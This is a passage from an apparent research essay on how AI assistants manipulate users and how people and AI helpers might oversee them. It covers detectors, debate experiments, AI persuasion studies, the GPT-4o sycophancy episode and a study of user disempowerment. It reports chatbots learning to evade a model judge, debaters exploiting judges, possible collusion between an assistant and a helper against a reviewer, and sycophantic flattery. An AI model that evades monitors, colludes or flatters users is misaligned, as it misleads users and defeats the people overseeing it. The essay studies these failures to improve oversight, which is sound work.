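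Everyone in the experiment dealt with a manipulative chatbot, so an interface that flagged every message would have done well. People might reject an honest adviser's good advice just as firmly if it carried the same labels. Most of the effect may also have come from disclosing the hidden incentive. A label alone can even backfire. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) cites growing evidence that transparency labels for AI increase people's trust in the system.

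### Training against a learned concept

A detector that is good enough to warn people may be too weak to train against. The judge that Akbulut and colleagues used caught 93.8% of the manipulative cues in clear cases, so it missed about 6%. If an assistant tries different manipulative messages and the judge's misses are independent, the chance that at least one message goes undetected is 1 − 0.938<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* tries, or 47% after ten and 96% after fifty. Training involves many thousands of tries and reinforces the messages that go undetected. In the experiments with simulated users, a chatbot learned to evade a model judge this way, by talking users out of bookings instead of lying about them.

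In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes a wider trade-off in brain-like AI, where a reward function scores what happens and a separate learning process "sculpts" the system's desires to predict that score. If sculpting goes on too long, the desires fit the reward too closely, including its mistakes. A penalty for lying has the same effect on the learning process as a penalty for getting caught lying, so he expects the system to end up wanting not to get caught.

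The obvious remedy is to stop the shaping early, while the system's concept of lying still resembles ours. People do something like this with addictive drugs. Many have learned to think of a drug as bad before ever trying it, so they never take it and never get the reward that would change their minds. An assistant that had learned from clear cases to avoid manipulating people might likewise hold back a compliment that would be rewarded, and so never learn how well compliments work.

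But stopping the shaping also stops the correction of mistakes. The system keeps the idea of manipulation it had at that point, which depends partly on the order in which it met its examples. Byrnes thinks switching off this learning everywhere at a set time would be too crude. He sees more promise in blocking only certain updates in certain situations, but says he has no elegant solution.

The definition-first view also has to live with uncorrected mistakes, because a written definition stays as it was on the day somebody wrote it.

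### Judging plans by a learned concept

Another approach is to apply the concept before the agent acts. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes sketches an AI that wants to make paperclips and scores each plan on how well it matches two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". It picks a plan that does well on both. The second idea has to cover the whole course of the plan, because an AI that cared only whether people *ended up* in control could take over now and hand power back later.

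Ruth's assistant could score each plan on "Ruth books a scan" and "Ruth makes up her own mind", then multiply the two scores. With invented numbers, flattery might score 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second, which gives 0.27. The plain statistic might score 0.5 and 0.95, which gives about 0.48, so the assistant would give her the statistic. The model learned the phrase "makes up her own mind" from how people use it, without anyone defining it.

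Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents instead use a learned model of a person's judgement. Before each action, the agent predicts how highly its overseer would rate the possible actions after careful thought, then takes the one with the highest predicted rating. Because it acts on the prediction rather than the rating it later receives, it gains nothing by charming the overseer afterwards. If the overseer would disapprove of showing someone the climbing video, the agent doesn't show it, even if the viewer would have been delighted. Researchers have tested MONA, a closely related training method that adds an overseer's approval to the immediate reward.

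Both designs still have the nearest unblocked strategy problem. If the agent compares a million messages it could send to Ruth, it is quite likely to pick one that scores too high under the learned concept, even if the agent has no goal of deceiving anyone. Designers can limit the damage by giving the agent a short list of ordinary options, but this rules out some good ideas that nobody would have listed.

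### Cases nobody labelled

Suppose a model is trained on examples in which every manipulative message is false and serves the speaker, and every innocent message is true and serves the listener. The model must then classify a message from someone who lists real plane crashes to keep a friend at home. The list is true but serves the speaker. "Manipulation means saying false things" and "manipulation means serving yourself at the listener's expense" both fit the training examples perfectly, but only the second definition counts the list as manipulation.

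Armstrong's concept extrapolation is meant for cases where an AI's examples no longer settle how a concept applies. The AI should detect this, work out the plausible ways to extend the concept, and choose sensibly between them, with people's help if necessary, instead of silently adopting one. This would be a large improvement on a classifier that gives a confident answer whether or not its examples support one.

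Asking people what counts as manipulation is harder for an AI assistant than asking them what counts as a hot dog, because the assistant may have a stake in the answer. When it asks whether a new kind of persuasion is acceptable, its wording can influence the reply, which is another reason to rely on judges who never use the assistant.

Unlabelled cases will be common. In the Google DeepMind evaluation, effects on people differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or US. The researchers had validated their judge only on policy conversations, so they didn't use it to count cues in the health and finance conversations. With the hidden goal alone, the model used manipulative cues in 22.3% of its responses to simulated people and 8.8% of its responses to real ones. A detector also needs information about what came before a message. Ruth asked for her morning guilt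 trip, but it looks like emotional blackmail to anyone who didn't see the request.

### Definitions in law and company rules

Governments and companies have had to write rules on manipulation before this research is finished. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only where these practices cause or are likely to cause significant harm. In their own evaluation, they count manipulation as harmful whatever its outcome, because it undermines a person's reasoning. If flattery gets Ruth to a scan that saves her life, the Act's harm condition isn't met, but Akbulut and colleagues would still object to the flattery.

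Krook worries about the harm condition for a different reason. The Act covers significant harm that builds up over time, but he doubts it will prevent the damage a chatbot can do through months of conversations that each seem harmless. He also notes that the definition of manipulation is still disputed and varies by field. It may mean undermining a patient's consent in medicine, deceiving voters in politics, and getting people to trade at an artificial price in finance.

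OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe in ordinary language how each company's models should behave. Akbulut and colleagues report that several developers now refer to manipulation or related ideas in public documents like these.

Whether such wordings count as prior definitions depends on how many cases they decide by themselves. The Act's harm condition decides some, since it excludes harmless influence from the ban, and a list of eight cues decides more. But a reader who lacks the concept of manipulation couldn't use either to judge whether the photograph of the lung exploits Ruth's fear or informs it. These rules are definitions in the loose sense that medical ethics has a definition of informed consent, and applying them to any hard case requires a concept the reader has already learned.

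Judges interpret the Act, and a chatbot can't retrain them, but a company's rules may be interpreted by the model they govern. Further training can change how that model interprets them, so "manipulation" could come to cover less and less even if the wording of the rules stayed the same. Companies could guard against this by having people, or a frozen copy of an earlier model, read the rules and check the current model's verdicts against theirs.

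### The first experiments

Anyone who thinks a model can learn the concept of manipulation without a definition should first test whether people need one. Researchers could have two groups of annotators label the same conversations, giving one group a written definition and the other only the word "manipulation". If annotators in the second group agreed with each other about as often as those in the first, the definition would make little difference. If they agreed much less often, the existing datasets would have been measuring how annotators apply the instructions, rather than a concept they already share.

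The annotators should come from several countries. Researchers should also publish every annotator's answer, because a model trained only on the majority's answers can't learn where people disagree.

As a harder test, researchers could freeze a detector, train a chatbot that is rewarded for getting past it, and have new judges check a sample of what the detector lets through for manipulation after each round of training. If the amount of manipulation they found rose a little and then levelled off, the detector's learned concept would be robust enough to train chatbots against, at least for a chatbot of that size. If it kept rising, the detector might still be suitable for warning people like those in the labelling experiment, provided that someone first tested the warnings on an honest adviser.

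## Human oversight, in experiments and in deployed systems

A detector that is too weak to train against can still help a person make the final decision. Supporters of oversight expect reviewers, with help from other AI systems, to notice and penalise manipulation case by case, without needing a general definition. When an assistant finds a new trick, reviewers can start penalising it as soon as they recognise it, whereas a frozen classifier will keep missing it.

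### A helper for the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer and a second AI system, the helper, read Ruth's conversations with her health assistant. The helper points out that a compliment contained no information about the scan, and that the assistant earns a point when she books. The reviewer then decides whether to deduct a point.

Review can make honesty the better strategy for the assistant even if reviewers miss some flattery. In the earlier example, flattery led to a booking 90% of the time and the plain statistic 50% of the time. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of the flattering messages and wrongly penalises a share *f* of the honest ones, the assistant's expected reward is 0.90 − *c* for flattery and 0.50 − *f* for the statistic. The statistic gives the higher reward if *c* − *f* is above 0.40.

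In an invented example, a reviewer working alone catches 50% of the flattery and wrongly penalises 20% of the honest messages. The difference is 0.30, and flattery still earns more reward than honesty. If a helper raises her catch rate to 80% without adding false alarms, the difference is 0.60 and flattery no longer earns more. But if the helper makes her suspicious of everything, and she penalises 95% of the flattery and 70% of the honest messages, the difference falls to 0.25, which is worse than having no helper. If she reads only one conversation in ten, the deduction has to be ten times as large to have the same effect.

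But the helper also influences the reviewer, who may follow its advice when it is wrong. The assistant still gains by misleading her, and now also by misleading the helper. If the helper's reward depends on how often she agrees with it, it gains by persuading her whether or not it is right. In the worst case, the two systems might both do better by cooperating against her.

So adding a helper doesn't remove the incentive to manipulate. Experiments can test whether it makes manipulation harder, and researchers have mostly run them on factual questions whose answers they know.

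### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so human judgement could still improve accuracy there.

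In a new round of tests, unaided raters judged 69.3% of those 280 sentences correctly. Raters who saw the AI's search results and the passages it had picked out, but not its conclusions, judged 73.3% correctly. Most other kinds of help made no significant difference overall. When the AI was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided raters, but when it was wrong they did worse, because they trusted it too much. The passages alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

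That suggests Ruth's reviewer would do better with a helper that highlights the compliment and shows how the assistant earns points than with one that announces "manipulation, 92% confident". But the helper would still choose what to highlight, and a misleading selection of true passages could steer the reviewer too.

When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with raters who had more practice, the passages no longer improved accuracy. Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence were now less accurate than those who worked alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also stresses how hard it is to help judges who can see the output of an AI that is usually right. A company that tested its helper once and then relied on it for a year might not notice that the helper had started to make reviewers less accurate.

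### Two advisers on opposite sides

Debate is meant to counter the helper's influence by giving it an opponent. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. If one debater says something false, the other has a reason to expose it. Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, expected lying convincingly to be harder than refuting a lie.

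In the newest test, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in an exchange with Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the model argued for opposite statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. In the comparison condition, "consultancy", one copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time, and the person could question the model.

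| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people, but a lone adviser didn't. The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the people in the debate condition started below 50%. If the debate had only confused them all into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by about nine points. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and someone tossing a coin 92 times would match or beat their final score about one time in eleven. The result for group votes is more convincing.

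More confident people were also right more often. Among those who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, but 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right. Reviewers could therefore choose to penalise only what they feel sure about. However, just 28% of the judgements were that confident, so most doubtful messages would go unpunished.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19, where debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9% and consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. But a one-turn version of debate in the fact-checking study didn't help raters. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier experiments also had mixed results, and debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. That setup may be a fair model of oversight, since an AI system often knows things about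 its own work that the reviewer doesn't.

AI judges are the weak point. A company can't have people read every conversation, so it will want models to do most of the judging. In the table, debate helped one model but made another much worse, though the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance. Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help either, because they tended to conform. In panels of seven copies of the same model, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and switched to the right one 27.8% of the time. If that pattern holds more widely, a reviewer with several AI helpers should get them from different developers.

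Researchers have begun to train models through debate, which is a harder test because the debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training improved accuracy on maths problems but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment, debate training led to less exploitation of the reward than ordinary training on AI feedback did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work that compared several kinds of oversight, including debate. Every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer, though debate held up best.

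### How persuasive the overseen system can be

A reviewer may have to deal with a system that argues better than any person she has met. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The researchers work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In most conversations, the persuader tried to move someone towards a position on a UK policy, and the person rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

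The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Most of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still lost to it by about four points.

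In a separate study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

One finding helps explain why the AI beat the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers slowed it to human speed and human-length messages, it made about 12 and only tied with them. A developer could therefore weaken an AI's influence on its reviewers by limiting how much it may write to them, without deciding what counts as manipulation. The limit would also weaken honest explanations, and it would be only a partial defence, because the slowed AI still moved people by nearly ten points.

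The second, more worrying finding is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. So a reviewer apparently can't rely much on her own sense of whether the assistant has been honest with her.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about one-off political conversations, but less so about oversight, because the reviewer's rating goes into training long before the effect wears off.

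None of these people were acting as overseers. They had no helper and no opposing AI, nobody had told them to look for tricks, and most of the questions had no agreed right answer. The experiments therefore don't show that oversight fails, but they do make it hard to rely on a reviewer whose only source of information is the system she is judging. Training can make this worse. When people can't judge answers well, their ratings reward answers that merely look good, and wrong answers can become more convincing.

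### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become much too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

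The events before the release matter more for the dispute about definitions. The automated tests looked good, and so did a trial of the new model with a small number of users, but some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers had to decide whether that feeling was enough reason to hold back the update, and they released it because the users in the trial had liked it.

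A supporter of oversight can point out that the testers sensed a problem without defining or measuring it, and that the company would have avoided the mistake by listening to them. People noticed the fault again after release and reversed it within days. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch on the basis of such impressions even when the numbers look good, which is roughly what supporters of oversight recommend.

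Someone who wants definitions first could argue that this episode supports their view. OpenAI's written rules already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time, but no test before launch measured it. The uneasy testers were mostly concerned about tone and style. If someone had turned the written rule into a test, managers would have had a sycophancy score to weigh against the other results, instead of only the testers' unease.

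The two accounts are compatible. Testing for one named fault would have helped here, as it would have with the chatbot that talked users out of booking. Such a test requires much less than a general definition of manipulation.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

The fault in the withdrawn update was easy to see because it affected so many people at once. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand is much harder to see. *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic researchers and published in January 2026, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude assistant from one week of December 2025.

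The researchers call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's belief that the neighbours are spying on them, call the user's partner "toxic", or write every message in a courtship for the user to send word for word.

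Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it or otherwise shown that they held it. In 0.018%, they had taken an action that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since people who regret something don't always return to the conversation to say so.

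An AI model made these classifications. More than 95% of its verdicts fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This standard is lenient because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The rates are a better guide to where problems cluster than to exactly how often they occur.

The researchers studied what users thought of such exchanges in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The above-average approval mentioned earlier, for conversations with moderate or severe potential, held for all three kinds of disempowerment. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their values, probably because many of the latter had already expressed regret.

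Companies don't usually train on raw ratings alone, so the researchers tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer and supplies the reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. These were about as disempowering as replies picked without the model. So the model didn't favour disempowering replies the way users seemed to, but it didn't select against them either.

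Nobody could read all 1.5 million conversations in the study, so the researchers wrote descriptions of each level of severity and had a model apply them. Those descriptions are working definitions, though narrow ones that the researchers can revise. People may be able to judge a sample of conversations case by case without such definitions, but oversight at this scale requires someone to write down what to look for.

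### Approval and consent

A user's thumbs-up is evidence of valid consent to an assistant's influence only if people are less likely to approve when their consent would be invalid, for instance because they have been misinformed. A company therefore can't treat a thumbs-up as permission just because it shows that the user was happy with how the assistant influenced them.

Suppose 10% of conversations leave the user with a distorted belief. If users approve of 80% of those and 70% of the rest (again invented figures), a conversation with a thumbs-up has an 11.3% chance of having left a distorted belief, slightly higher than the 10% for all conversations. The real ratings show the same pattern, at least for false beliefs, so a user's approval at the time is weak evidence that they validly permitted the influence.

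OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the low ratings for regretted actions fit that. Ratings given in hindsight would therefore catch some bad advice about what to do, but they would miss many false beliefs, because the people who adopted them mostly kept believing them and stayed satisfied.

It also doesn't follow that everyone who gave a thumbs-up to a disempowering conversation was wronged. Many of them had asked the assistant to decide for them, as Ruth did with her morning coaching, and people are entitled to defer to someone they trust. But we can't tell from a rating whether it came from someone like Ruth, who knew what she was asking for, or from someone who would have objected if they had known how the assistant was trained. In medicine, informed consent depends on what a person knew and how freely they chose before the treatment, and a thumbs-up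 afterwards records neither.

### What the field data leave open

Neither case establishes what caused the behaviour. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a comparison with the user ratings removed, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. In the rated Claude conversations, disempowerment potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June, soon after Anthropic released two new models. But the increase was gradual, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, different people were leaving ratings, or people had become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

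The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People may have liked the warmth in these exchanges and put up with the bad advice. An experiment that randomly assigned users to different replies could separate the effect of the warmth on ratings from the effect of the advice.

It is even harder to extend the results to more capable systems. All this behaviour was crude enough for a person or a model to recognise in a transcript. A system that manipulated people more skilfully might leave no recognisable sign, and the measured rate would then fall while the problem grew. Low rates in field data are reassuring only to the extent that reviewers could have detected the behaviour they were looking for.

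### Testing reviewers on manipulation

The experiments on helpers and debate test whether people can find the truth. Researchers who favour oversight most urgently need to test whether the same methods help people spot manipulation. They could take real advice conversations, secretly train some assistants to push a product or an opinion, and mix their transcripts with those of honest assistants. Reviewers would work alone or with highlighted passages, a verdict, or two helpers arguing opposite sides. The measure should be the share of manipulative conversations they catch minus the share of honest ones they wrongly flag, since that difference determines whether an assistant benefits from manipulation.

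Researchers could also compare reviewers who interact with the assistant with reviewers who only read its logs, as suggested earlier, and vary how much the assistant may write. They should repeat the test after several weeks of practice, given how quickly the fact-checking help stopped working.

Researchers would then test whether the best arrangement holds up when an assistant is trained against it. They would reward the assistant for bookings, deduct points when the assisted reviewers objected, and have a fresh group of judges, with more time and full knowledge of the assistant's incentives, check what the reviewers did not object to. If reviewers kept learning to recognise new tricks about as fast as the assistant found them, that would strongly support correcting manipulation case by case. Researchers could run the same test on MONA's overseer, who approves each step before its results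 are known.

Companies could start working on consent without waiting for any of this. Before a long course of advice, they could ask a random sample of users what kinds of influence they want, and afterwards show them what the assistant did and what it was rewarded for. Comparing those answers with the thumbs-up ratings from the same conversations would show how often approval differs from informed permission.
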